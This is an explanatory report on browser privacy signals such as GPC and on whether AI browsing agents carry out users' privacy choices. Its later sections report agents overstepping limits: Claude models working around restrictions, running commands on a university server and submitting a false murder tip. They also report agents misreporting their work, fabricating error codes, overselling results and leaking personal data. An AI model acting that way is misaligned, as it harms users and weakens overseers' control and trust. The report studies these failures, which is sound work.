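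There is better evidence that the law made a difference at all. Google's websites and analytics tools never responded to DNT, even though Chrome let people send it. But Google built an automatic response to GPC into its advertising products, and it extends that response state by state as new laws take effect. Amazon wouldn't have counted DNT headers, but it disclosed that it received about 349.5 million opt-outs from behavioural advertising in 2025, most of them from visits with GPC already on. That figure counts requests rather than people.

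### What one fine is worth

The FedEx penalty gives a value for F in the rule p × F + G > L. Dividing the five GPC penalties California imposed in 2026 by the roughly 4,200 sites that failed webXray's audit gives an estimate for p of about 0.12 percent a year. Even if every penalty were as large as FedEx's, the expected penalty for a typical failing site would be about $3,500 a year.

L is harder to estimate. Google's paper opposing the European proposal for a browser signal cites research finding that advertising space sells for 50 to 60 percent less without consent. Zimmeck puts publishers' gain from targeted advertisements at only about 4 percent. Google sells advertising and Zimmeck helped to found GPC, so neither is neutral. The next table applies both figures to a publisher that gets no other benefit from complying (G is zero). It shows how much targeted advertising revenue the publisher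 could earn from Californians who send GPC before ignoring the signal became profitable.

| Chance of a penalty in a year | Expected penalty | Break-even revenue if opt-outs halve it | Break-even revenue if targeting adds 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | $3,500 | $7,000 | $91,000 |
| 5% | $149,000 | $298,000 | $3.9 million |

At the lower chance, many commercial publishers would profit from ignoring the signal on either estimate of L. At a 5 percent chance, whether they would profit depends heavily on who is right about advertising revenue.

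The calculation is crude because part of FedEx's fine was for other violations, and because it leaves out lawsuits, lawyers' fees and the cost of quarterly testing. More importantly, regulators don't pick companies at random. Most companies in the table of penalties are well known. Such companies probably face a much higher chance of a penalty than 0.12 percent, while obscure sites may face almost none. This would explain why large companies are paying for compliance work while so many sites still fail. The low value of p also suggests that California would gain more from testing thousands of sites automatically than from doubling its fines.

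### Browsers have to offer it from January 2027

Until now, few people have had an easy way to send GPC. Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo support it, but Chrome, Safari and Edge do not without an extension. At the August session, Zimmeck showed that the July 2026 version of Chrome, the most popular browser, still had a setting for Do Not Track, which websites may ignore. Chrome users still needed an extension to send GPC, which websites must obey.

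The California Opt Me Out Act (AB 566) requires browser makers to offer an easy-to-use opt-out signal from 1 January 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, after vetoing a broader bill in 2024 that would also have covered phones. Mobile apps still have no equivalent signal.

The law could sharply increase the number of signals, which would also raise L. A rise in signals also helped turn advertisers against DNT, but they could abandon it because it was voluntary. California counts violations individually, so penalties could grow with the number of people a company ignores. But settlements so far have ranged only from about $0.9 million to $3 million, even though the companies differ greatly in size.

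### Europe's binding signal

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding Article 88b to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Websites would have to let people give or refuse consent through a machine-readable signal, and respect their choice once technical standards were ready. According to PPC Land, websites would have 24 months to comply and browser makers 48, with small and medium-sized browser makers exempt. Media companies wouldn't have to obey the signal, because the Commission didn't want to undermine the funding of journalism. The EU's data protection authorities supported the idea in February 2026.

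Google led the opposition. It commissioned a study from Implement Consulting Group, which estimated that consent rates would fall by 60 to 65 percent and that European businesses would lose €40 billion to €50 billion a year in advertising revenue. The estimate was based on Apple's App Tracking Transparency, which since 2021 has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people. According to a Google paper in the German parliament's lobby register, about 78 percent of people refuse. When Apple asks a more neutrally worded question for its own advertisements, 25 percent agree, compared with around 70 percent on European cookie banners.

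Google thinks people say no to a central question because they can't see which site they would be helping. noyb, a privacy group chaired by the Austrian activist Max Schrems, thinks banners trick people into saying yes. It claims that only 3 to 10 percent of people want tracking and that manipulative designs raise consent to as much as 90 percent. Neither account fits the banner experiment by Farronato and colleagues very well. With a neutral banner, more than 60 percent of their participants accepted everything, far above noyb's figure. But so many participants chose whichever answer was quickest that the 70 percent in Google's paper is weak evidence of how much people valued the site.

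The €40 billion estimate also assumes that a single choice would apply everywhere. noyb correctly replied that the Commission's text contained no such "kill switch", since people could still consent to a particular site for a particular purpose. Zimmeck adds that GPC hasn't disrupted online advertising in any American state. The largest browsers don't yet send GPC, however, which weakens this evidence.

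The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed Article 88b from its draft in June 2026. noyb said Germany, France and Poland had pushed for this. On 21 October the Council agreed its negotiating position without the article, as Rijo reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). It listed six purposes for which cookies would need no consent, such as measuring ads matched only to the page they appear on, and proposed that a site wait four months after a refusal before asking again. Germany thought three months was enough. It voted against the final text, along with Austria and Estonia (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

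The European Parliament could still restore the signal. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package, and in October *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the two camps as still far apart. No vote had been reported by early December 2026. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can negotiate a final law with the Council only after that.

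### Can a browser say yes?

Google's best legal argument is that consent under the GDPR must be specific and informed. Someone who clicks "accept" in a browser's settings would be agreeing to data use by millions of companies she has never heard of, for purposes nobody has explained, and that can't be valid consent. GPC's supporters don't really dispute this. Zimmeck concedes that GPC can express a refusal but not consent.

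But the GDPR requires only consent to be specific, not refusal, so a browser can refuse for every site at once. Zimmeck argues that Article 88b wouldn't need a single mechanism for both consent and refusal, and that EU authorities could treat GPC as refusing or withdrawing consent. He thinks websites should then stop showing banners for the purposes it covers. The practical dispute is therefore whether a site may ask again after the browser has refused. If it may, the banners come back, and Google's paper predicts that sites would press people to change their browser settings.

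Another option is a signal that can convey specific consent. In September 2026, 19 organizations wrote to EU lawmakers in favour of Article 88b. Rijo's *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (2026) reports that their letter cites Advanced Data Protection Control, a system noyb helped develop that lets users agree to named purposes for named companies. Some W3C reviewers wanted GPC to be more flexible in this way. In October they approved its design "with concerns", partly because it is tied to American law and has no way to add further choices.

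A signal that can express everything in a banner needs an interface to collect users' answers, and someone has to design it. Google objects that the legality of a publisher's data use would then depend on how another company's browser presented the choices. The objection is serious, though odd coming from Google, whose own browser, Chrome, would present them to more people than any other. A browser maker that hid "reject all" behind a settings button, as some banners do, would affect every site at once, and it might well have an advertising business of its own.

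The replies from supporters of Article 88b don't fully deal with this. noyb's answer, that the signal could still let people favour a trusted newspaper and refuse Google, doesn't address who would control the screen. Cláudio Teixeira of the European consumer organization BEUC argued, in a statement published with noyb's *Open Letter*, that the signal was the only part of the package meant to make consumers' lives simpler. That is a good reason to want it, but it doesn't solve the gatekeeper problem. Any law that gives browsers this role would also need rules on how they ask, as the GDPR already has for websites.

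### Germany tried a voluntary version

Germany had already created a legal framework for "consent management services", which store a person's choices and pass them to individual websites. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* that, at the last moment, the digital ministry under Volker Wissing wrote the 2025 regulation so that websites and trackers could ignore these services. By June 2026, the federal data protection commissioner had certified only one such service.

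A year or so is a short trial, and a small German service has far less reach than a browser. But the scheme has the same weakness as DNT. A site that ignores the service faces no penalty and can keep showing its own banner, which is designed to get users to consent. The service therefore can't promise its users fewer banners, so it has little to offer them.

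## Do browser agents carry out their users' privacy choices?

Tests have found that some browser agents don't send GPC, so it can't protect their users, and that some click "accept all" even when a site offers "reject all". Agents refuse cookies far more often when their users tell them to, but some still accept them often enough that the instruction alone isn't reliable.

### No agent sent GPC

Ukani and colleagues tested eight commercial agents in late 2025, and none of them sent GPC or DNT. They didn't class this as a vulnerability because they counted only risks that a person would avoid by using the agent's underlying browser directly. Ordinary browsers usually don't send either header until the user turns it on.

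The study doesn't show what happens to a preference the user has already set, but the agents' design suggests an answer. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Google's Project Mariner and Browserbase's Director run their browsers on remote servers, where the settings on a user's computer have no effect. The open-source agent Browser Use opens the user's copy of Chrome, but with a separate profile. If Ana lives in California, has GPC on and sends one of these agents to buy shoes, she probably loses her opt-out for that errand. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is more likely to preserve it, because it is an extension inside the browser she already uses.

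This would be easy to fix because the browser adds the header, so sending it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction correctly. Asking each user once during setup would also address the complaint that users never chose to send the signal.

### Eight agents and a shoe shop

For the banner test, the researchers sent each agent to a list of shoes that linked to product pages on other domains. One of those pages had a cookie banner on which "deny all" took no more effort than "accept all". The banner left the product information visible, covered it, or replaced it until the agent answered.

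| Agent | Information visible | Information covered | Information withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use | Rejects | Closes banner | Accepts |
| Claude for Chrome | Ignores banner | Rejects | Rejects |
| ChatGPT Agent | Bypasses banner | Closes banner | Accepts |
| Perplexity Comet | Blocks banner | Blocks banner | Blocks banner |
| Amazon Nova Act | Ignores banner | Accepts | Accepts |
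| Project Mariner | Tells user it will accept | Tells user it will accept | Tells user it will accept |
| Director | Closes banner | Bypasses banner | Rejects |
| Browser Use with Chrome | Ignores banner | Bypasses banner | Accepts |
| Browser Use with Chromium | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

Several agents chose "accept all" only when the page withheld the price until they answered the banner. "Deny all" would have revealed the price just as quickly, so needing to get past the banner doesn't explain their choice. ChatGPT Agent could have read the price in the page's source code without answering. The table lists one behaviour per setting, so it doesn't show how often an agent would act differently on another attempt.

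In two rows, the model did not decide how to respond to the banner. Comet's ad blocker removes the banner before it reaches the model. Browser Use with Chromium comes with an extension called "I still don't care about cookies", which gets rid of banners by accepting them, so Browser Use's developers had in effect accepted every banner in advance.

Permission prompts worked in much the same way. Only three of the agents could respond to them, and fixed settings decided most of the outcomes. Browser Use let every site send notifications, and the reason given in its source code is to avoid fingerprinting. Five agents inherited Chrome's practice of automatically granting some storage access requests, which can let a third party use its tracking cookies.

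Across 15 measurements, Ukani and colleagues found 30 vulnerabilities, with at least two in every agent and seven in Director. Some are less serious than the total suggests. Seven are cases where an agent sends page contents to a model on a company's servers, which is how most commercial agents work. Others are plainly serious. Six agents gave no warning about a known phishing page, and Browser Use, running a Claude model, clicked through a security warning to finish its task.

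The leaks of personal information were worse than the cookie results. The researchers invented a user called Sarah and gave the agents her details in several ways, such as in an earlier chat message. Claude Computer Use and Director gave her login, age, race and sexual orientation to a shoe page that asked for them, even when the price was already visible. Director also gave it her credit card number. Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) call this kind of behaviour "agentic oversharing" in *SPILLage*.

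The researchers sent developers 13 reports. Perplexity fixed its missing phishing warnings, Amazon paid a bounty and kept investigating, and Google gave the report it received the second-highest priority. OpenAI dismissed its one report, Anthropic asked for more information about three, and Browser Use never replied. Browserbase dismissed all four reports about Director, but by mid-November it had replaced the outdated browser described in one of them. None of the 13 reports concerned cookie banners or missing GPC headers, so the responses don't show whether developers regard clicking "accept all" as a fault.

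### Telling the agent to refuse

*Invisible Consent* (Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues, 2026) tested what browser agents do when a user asks them to reject cookies. The researchers ran 24,120 trials using the Browser Use software with six models, on mock websites that opened with a cookie banner blocking the page. The tasks involved weather, shopping, social feeds or a minimal page. In some trials the agent got no extra instruction, in others the researchers added "You MUST deny all cookies for user privacy," and in a third set they framed the task as an emergency.

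Without a privacy instruction, agents accepted cookies in 84.5 percent of the trials in which they answered the cookie banner (5,213 of 6,169). When told to deny all cookies, they accepted them in 14.4 percent of such trials (917 of 6,351).

| Model | Accepted, no instruction | Accepted, told to deny all |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.0% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.1% | 1.8% |
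| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 73.9% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 70.3% | 3.2% |

The 14.4 percent average describes none of these models well, because two of them account for most of the disobedience and the other four accepted 8 percent of the time or less. Gemini 2.5 Pro is more capable than Gemini 2.5 Flash but disobeyed more than nine times as often, so users can't assume that a better model they pay for will be more obedient.

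The design of the banner mattered even more than the choice of model when the agent had no instruction.

| Banner design | Accepted, no instruction | Accepted, told to deny all |
|---|---|---|
| No decline button | 100.0% | 46.7% |
| Pre-checked | 98.7% | 37.3% |
| Manipulative language | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| "Accept" highlighted | 95.1% | 13.6% |
| Tricolor | 95.0% | 7.5% |
| Control | 92.0% | 5.2% |
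| Invisible label | 90.1% | 4.6% |
| "Decline" highlighted | 61.8% | 1.0% |
| Consequence banner | 24.6% | 2.8% |

Highlighting "decline" cut the agents' acceptance rate by 30 percentage points compared with the control. When Farronato and colleagues put "reject all" on top for human visitors, acceptance hardly changed. The comparison is rough because the two design changes differ, but it suggests that agents without instructions may respond to emphasis that people mostly ignore. The drop also suggests that these agents have no settled preference about cookies, since a different banner could turn most acceptances into refusals.

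If a banner has no decline button, an agent can't easily both refuse and finish its task, so counting its acceptance as plain disobedience is a little harsh, although it could have stopped and told the user. Excluding that design and the pre-checked one, the figures under instruction average just under 7 percent across the other seven designs.

Both published percentages also exclude trials in which the agent never answered the banner. Including those trials lowers the percentages, though they are still large. If each kind of instruction got a third of the trials, agents accepted in about 65 percent of all trials without a privacy instruction and about 11 percent of those with one.

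Even a low error rate adds up over many banners. Suppose an agent answers 50 banners a week and its errors are independent. If it accepts 5.2 percent of banners, the rate for the control design under instruction, it will accept two or three a week on average and has only a 7 percent chance of refusing all 50. At Claude Sonnet 4's rate of 1.8 percent, the chance of refusing all 50 is still only about 40 percent.

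### Newer models on real websites

Saito and colleagues could control the banners on their mock sites. Real cookie settings are messier, and all six models are old as of December 2026. *WebSP-Eval* (Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly newer models on 28 live websites. In 24 of its 200 test cases, the agent was asked to manage cookies or tracking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 19 of these, Gemini 3 Pro completed 16, and GPT-5.1 completed 10. Gemma 3, a smaller model that people can run on their own computers, completed two.

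Many agents failed because they got lost in a site's menus or ran out of time, not because they clicked "accept". Most of the sites started with every cookie switched on, so an agent that didn't finish left the user exposed to tracking. That matters more in the United States than in Europe, where an unanswered banner legally counts as a refusal.

Agents also flipped switches that were already in the right position. An agent told to turn a setting off might not notice that it was already off, and turn it on by clicking the switch. The researchers tried 62 tasks twice, once with the settings initially on and once with them off. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 19 tasks only when the settings started on, and in 8 only when they started off. On the gaming site Steam, Gemini 3 Pro turned off the right options but never clicked "Save Changes".

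Worse, agents often ended such tasks as if they had succeeded, so users would have no reason to check. Results also varied between attempts. On a subset of tasks chosen to include many earlier failures, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded at least once in three tries on 90 percent of the tasks, but all three times on only 51 percent. The second figure matters more for a privacy setting, because one mistake can be enough to share the data.

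### Pages that push back

Agents don't always fall for manipulation. Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025), in *Machine-Readable Ads*, copied an Austrian news site and asked three models to summarize its main article. When a plain banner blocked the page, the models accepted in 28 of 30 trials. When the banner used crude pressure, including a claim that "97.3% of users choose full activation", they never accepted. They didn't refuse either, because none opened the settings that contained the "deny all" option.

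This seems to contradict the 98.6 percent acceptance that Saito and colleagues found for manipulative language. The most likely explanation is that the Austrian banner was so blatant that the models treated it as a scam, though it was only one design tested 30 times. If so, a website could easily avoid this by wording its banner more politely.

The same models were less cautious about a sweepstake. The researchers asked each agent to enter any contest it found and gave it a made-up credit card in case it needed one. The only contest came with a paid newspaper subscription. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet bought the subscription in every trial, and Gemini 2.0 Flash bought it in seven of ten. The user had asked only to enter a contest, although one could argue that handing over a card meant agreeing to pay.

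Part of the problem may be that agents don't notice the manipulation. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, had a GPT-5 agent look for dark patterns in the pages where data brokers let Californians request their data. Given definitions alone, the agent agreed with human reviewers on 70.8 percent of judgments. Examples and step-by-step guidance raised this to 86.7 percent. With that help, it found every case in which a distracting element competed with the one the user needed. It found only 40.5 percent of the cases of hidden information, and hiding the refusal option is also the tactic that works best on people.

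These rates are probably close to a best case for GPT-5, because the agent in that study was searching for dark patterns, while a shopping agent has other tasks. On the larger group of 356 sites, the agent's software recorded 89 percent of the workflows as finished, but a stricter check found that 79 percent were. CAPTCHAs and other security barriers caused about a quarter of the failures.

More recent models are still easy to steer. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in nine simulated online marketplaces, using shopping tasks that each had a single best answer. Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6 percent of the time in neutral shops, but 17.3 percent of the time when shops used sponsored placement, preselected extras, urgency messages and similar techniques. The strongest model in that comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 91.0 to 53.8 percent.

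The shopping tests had no cookie banners, so they are indirect evidence about privacy choices, but they do suggest a remedy. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol more time to reason raised its score in one steering shop from 51.7 to 90.0 percent. In a much larger catalogue, it had never found the best product under steering. Its score rose to 80 percent when it had to commit to the user's objective before browsing and check its decision before buying. An agent could make a similar check before and after it answers a banner, though this would take some time.

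### Can software consent for someone?

Consent under the GDPR must be specific, informed and an indication of the person's own wishes. Rafael Vrecar, a researcher at TU Wien, concludes from the legal definition that AI can't consent on a user's behalf, and calls handing such reasoning over to AI an "absolute no-go".

He is clearly right about an agent that accepts cookies just to find the price of some shoes. The user has expressed no wish about cookies and doesn't know that the site asked about them. Asking for the price of shoes can't count as agreeing to let dozens of advertising companies build a profile. An instruction to "accept all cookies everywhere" does express a wish, but it is neither specific nor informed, which is the objection Google raised against consent through browser settings.

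The argument is weaker when the user makes the decision and the agent only carries it out. Suppose Ana reads what a news site wants to do with her data, agrees to audience measurement by one named company, and tells her agent to click the matching box. Ana has done the reasoning, and the agent does little more than a mouse would. Courts might still want proof that the agent clicked the box she chose, which would be reasonable given the error rates above.

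*The Privacy Guardian Agent* (2026) takes a similar middle position, treating a privacy agent as "a decision-support tool rather than a legal proxy". The user would set up a profile, review important decisions and be able to audit past ones. In a master's thesis, Kripa (2025) also designed an agent specifically to enforce cookie choices. It is hard to tell which decisions are important enough to review. If the agent asks the user to confirm every "yes", its prompts simply replace the cookie banners. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) discusses having agents ask only when they depart from the expected path, but leaves open how large a departure should trigger a question.

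These legal doubts apply when an agent consents but not when it refuses, for the same reason that a browser can refuse on every site at once.

Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) as guidance for organizations that use agents to process personal data. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, it treats an agent as a tool, not a legal actor, and leaves responsibility with whoever deploys the agent and decides its purposes. That doesn't settle whether a shopper's agent has validly answered a consent banner.

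### When websites take the click anyway

A website's software will usually act on the click whether or not it is valid consent. Saito and colleagues point out that tracking systems often treat such signals as permission. A TC string records the answer but not who gave it, so an advertising company that later receives the string sees an ordinary "yes".

The legal risk falls mainly on the website and its advertising partners, because under the GDPR a company that relies on consent must be able to show that the person gave it. A logged click doesn't show that if an agent made it. Even a human click may not be enough, since *Memory as cookies?* cites a count of 22 legal requirements for consent banners. Websites can often recognize agents by technical traces and could discard their consent, but they have little reason to check. Agents without instructions accepted 92 percent of the control banners,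 while people in the experiment by Farronato and colleagues accepted about 65 percent of the neutral banners. A site that counts agents' clicks will probably get more consent than it would from human visitors.

The user is unlikely to complain about a choice she never saw, and she can't easily withdraw consent that she doesn't know exists. How much the consent harms her depends partly on whether the provider deletes the browser's data, including the cookie, after each task. Ukani and colleagues found that Comet, ChatGPT Agent, Project Mariner and Director all kept some data between sessions, and Director neither told users about this nor let them delete the data. Nova Act and Browser Use separated third-party data less thoroughly than Chrome does, which made it easier to follow a user from site to site.

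An agent's refusal works only if the website respects it, and in a crawl by Bouhoula and colleagues, only 34.6 percent of the European sites with a reject option did. Instructed agents didn't accept in 85.6 percent of their answers. Combining the two figures, a user who said "deny all" would get what she asked for about 30 percent of the time. This estimate is only illustrative, because the figures come from very different websites. It would rise to just 35 percent if the agent never made a mistake, compared with 86 percent if websites always complied.

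## Does plain language solve the problem of stating limits?

The designers of earlier standards had to choose between P3P's long lists of codes, which confused even the people who wrote policies, and a single value like GPC's, which leaves no room for exceptions. A user of an AI agent can type "book a hotel under $200 and do not share my phone number unless you must". That sentence contains a task, a spending cap, a refusal and an exception to the refusal, and the user doesn't have to learn a format to write it.

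Language models make this possible because nobody has to define every concept in advance. Wright explains in *Here's Charlie!* that earlier web agents could exchange precise statements only after specialists had built a vocabulary for the subject and both sides had adopted it. Someone had to define degrees Celsius as a unit of temperature, for example. Language models cover far more concepts than anyone could encode by hand. But Wright adds that these concepts are vaguer and sometimes inconsistent, and that the claims in a model's output depend heavily on the surrounding conversation.

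The agent still has to work out what the user meant, though, and then keep to it.

### One sentence about a hotel

Suppose Ana gives her agent that instruction, and it finds a room for $185. Tax adds $26 and the hotel charges a $25 resort fee, so the bill is $236. Ana might have meant the $200 limit to cover only the room rate or the whole bill, and she might have meant it for one night or for a two-night stay. Once someone has settled what she meant, though, software only has to compare two numbers.

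"Unless you must" is harder to interpret. It could mean that the booking form marks the phone field as required, or that every hotel under $200 requires a number. On the first reading, any booking site can get Ana's number by making the field compulsory. On the second, the agent has to try a lot of hotels before it may disclose her number, and Ana may not want to wait.

Ana also can't foresee everything, and her sentence doesn't cover two cases that might come up. The booking site may have her number on file from an earlier trip and pass it to the hotel automatically. Or the agent could type in a made-up number, which would protect her privacy but leave the hotel unable to reach her.

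The task and the limit can conflict, too. Suppose the only hotel under $200 requires Ana's number, while another costs $210 but doesn't require it. The agent should ask her whether she would pay the extra $10 to keep her number private. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), a paper from JPMorgan's AI research group, gives some reason to doubt that it would ask. When agents faced rules that no honest answer could satisfy, they made things up, such as error codes, and kept doing so once they had started. The paper is about business agents under stricter rules than Ana's, including bans on redirecting customers. But if her agent also made up a website error, she wouldn't learn that her own limit was the obstacle.

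Ana can use a receipt to prove that the agent overspent, but it is harder to prove that the agent gave away her phone number. She may first suspect it when she gets a marketing call weeks later, and the caller could have got the number elsewhere. A log could show that the agent filled in the field, but the agent's provider may hold the log and can still argue that the agent had to fill it in.

An agent's own summary is weaker evidence than a log. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to check 8,600 real sessions with programming agents. In the public part of the data, 1.8 percent of sessions contained severe overselling, where the agent made misleading or false claims about its work. One agent reported that it had converted a set of software tests after deleting one that it couldn't convert. In sessions from Zhang's organization, Transluce,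 the rate was 0.1 percent, so the rate probably depends a good deal on the users and their tasks.

### Which limits agents break

Keeping to Ana's cap and protecting her phone number require different abilities, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) reports how often eight models broke several kinds of constraint in simulated economic settings. Its rule constraints, many of them numeric, roughly match Ana's cap, and its privacy constraints roughly match the limit on her phone number.

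| Model | Broke a rule | Broke a privacy constraint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5 | 2.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.3% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.7% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 20.2% | 28.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 34.0% |
| o3-mini | 28.7% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.6% | 35.4% |

GLM-5 was the best of the eight models at following rules and the worst at keeping to privacy constraints. GPT-5.4 broke privacy constraints more than nine times as often as it broke rules. A provider could truthfully advertise that its agent almost never breaks a spending rule without telling customers anything about what it does with their phone numbers. The percentages combine five scenarios and three settings for the intent behind the request, so they aren't estimates of how often an ordinary hotel booking would go wrong.

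Prohibitions may also weaken during a long task. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) covers 4,416 trials with models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. As conversations grew longer, the models became less likely to obey instructions not to do something, but kept following instructions to do something. Ana could try "leave the phone field blank" instead of "do not share my phone number", though the result doesn't show that rewording a prohibition would help.

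One possible cause is that training rewards finishing the task. In *CCTU* (2026), a test of tool use under complex constraints, every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 86.83 percent. Models often exceeded limits on the number of tool calls. The paper suggests that they learn by trial and error to reach the goal eventually, and so overlook such limits. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the cases below. More reasoning didn't reliably help. With its thinking mode on, GPT-5.1 followed limits on particular tools better but exceeded the overall limit more often.

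Tests may make agents look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and correct and wrong explanations had opposite effects. This suggests some failures come from models misjudging what a test is about. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but it also has data on real use that outsiders lack.

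*Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring of its Mythos Preview model found attempts to get around restrictions in under 0.01 percent of completions (single model outputs). This figure isn't comparable to the far higher rates in the table, because most outputs involve no restriction that the model could break, and one errand can take many outputs. If each errand took 100 outputs, each with a 0.01 percent chance of a breach, about 1 percent of errands would include one. The figure also leaves out anything that the monitoring missed.

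### Working around a restriction instead of stopping

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes failures outside simulations, in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. Most of the cases involve what the company calls "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

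While helping a researcher with a statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 obtained data from a state agency without paying the agency's fee. Another model couldn't reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, and ended up running commands on the university's server. Claude also got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. It submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before that step.

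Several of these restrictions came from a website or a tool rather than a user's sentence, so they are indirect evidence about limits like Ana's. But they resemble the hotel that demands a phone number, because the model met an obstacle while doing a task. The tasks were also ordinary and unrelated to hacking.

The best-known case involves a gap in the instructions. Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. It prohibited the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or making destructive submissions, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions" in general, according to the passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). On a page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the police tip form with an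 invented sighting and submitted it.

Whoever wrote that list had thought about what could go wrong but didn't anticipate false murder tips. A person would probably have understood that a ban on purchases and destructive submissions ruled out false tips too. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, Anthropic thinks that stating targets and permitted actions more clearly might have prevented some of the failures. It also points out that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. Most of them will write instructions for a task like booking a hotel less carefully than Anthropic wrote its list.

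The model submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September. If a company running its own test can take ten weeks to notice, Ana has little chance of catching a single form field. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact", which seems fair for the tip, since the site marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

### Asking the user

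Wright wants agents to consult their users when, and only when, they lack the context or confidence to go ahead. For Ana's booking, the agent might ask only whether she would rather pay $10 more or give her number. But an agent has to detect when it is unsure, and the model that submitted the murder tip evidently didn't check first.

An agent that asks too often causes approval fatigue, where people get tired of prompts and approve them without thinking. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) note that this has long happened on other systems, and cite earlier research on voice assistants in which people wanted control but disliked frequent interruptions. They expect the fatigue to be worse with agents, which may need many pieces of data for a single task.

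Their own study shows that people want both things at once. They asked 203 Americans to imagine training a future assistant and to decide which data it could share with which services. When a travel-booking service requested data that it needed, participants answered "always share" 32.6 percent of the time and "never share" 12.5 percent. In the remaining 55 percent of cases, they answered yes or no for that occasion and told the assistant to ask again next time. If Ana's agent made 40 such requests a week and she answered the same way, it would have to ask her again about 22 of them.

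People's answers also aren't very reliable. No participant gave appropriate permissions for every item, and participants shared too much far more often than too little. When they believed an unnecessary item was necessary, they shared it 78.2 percent of the time. Most people would probably say yes to a prompt that read "the hotel requires your phone number," whether or not that was true.

### Predicting the answer

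Wu and colleagues therefore propose predicting the answers. Their system combines a language model, which is given a person's earlier decisions, with a method that uses the decisions of similar people. Its predictions were 85.1 percent accurate overall. Without any record of the person's own choices, accuracy was 66.9 percent, and decisions from one to four earlier queries raised it by 10.8 percent. Accuracy reached 94.4 percent when the system predicted only the answers it was most confident about, leaving the rest for the user.

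These numbers are good enough for research but not for handing over personal data unsupervised. If a booking involves five pieces of information and errors are independent, a system that is 85.1 percent accurate gets all five right 45 percent of the time, and one that is 94.4 percent accurate does so 75 percent of the time. Some of the errors would be harmless refusals. But participants said yes to 78 percent of the travel-booking requests, so a program that always guessed "yes" would have done nearly as well on them.

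*PrivacySIM* (2026) draws a less hopeful conclusion from the same survey data. It emphasizes that people differ widely, and that the same person may share her location with one app but not another. Wu and colleagues stress that people are fairly consistent within a subject such as entertainment and often resemble one another. Both can be true, but consistency was lowest in travel, finance and shopping, the tasks people are likely to give an agent.

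Adding formal logic seems to help. Flemings (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, found that language models reasoned unreliably from examples of a user's past decisions. His system instead checks whether an old decision logically implies the same answer to a new request. If Ana has refused to let any hotel have her number, the system can refuse the next hotel that asks, but a refusal to one hotel implies nothing about others. This reduced the error rate by 40.6 percent on a measure that combines wrongly predicted and missed approvals.

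More fundamentally, past behaviour is a poor guide to what people want. If Ana has been clicking "yes" out of fatigue, a system trained on her clicks will give away her data on the same terms without even showing her the prompt. Prediction makes more sense for deciding when to ask than what to disclose.

### Writing a rule that other software checks

The remaining approach is to turn the sentence into fixed rules and have ordinary software enforce them. Ana's instruction might become:

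1. Block any payment if the total, including taxes and fees, is over $200.
2. Leave phone fields blank.
3. If a site won't continue without a number, try the next hotel that satisfies rule 1.
4. If there are no hotels left, ask Ana.

This brings back the formal language that plain English was supposed to replace, and the list looks much like the ordered rules that P3P's designers wanted browsers to apply. But a model can write the rules and read them back to Ana in English, and websites don't have to adopt her vocabulary.

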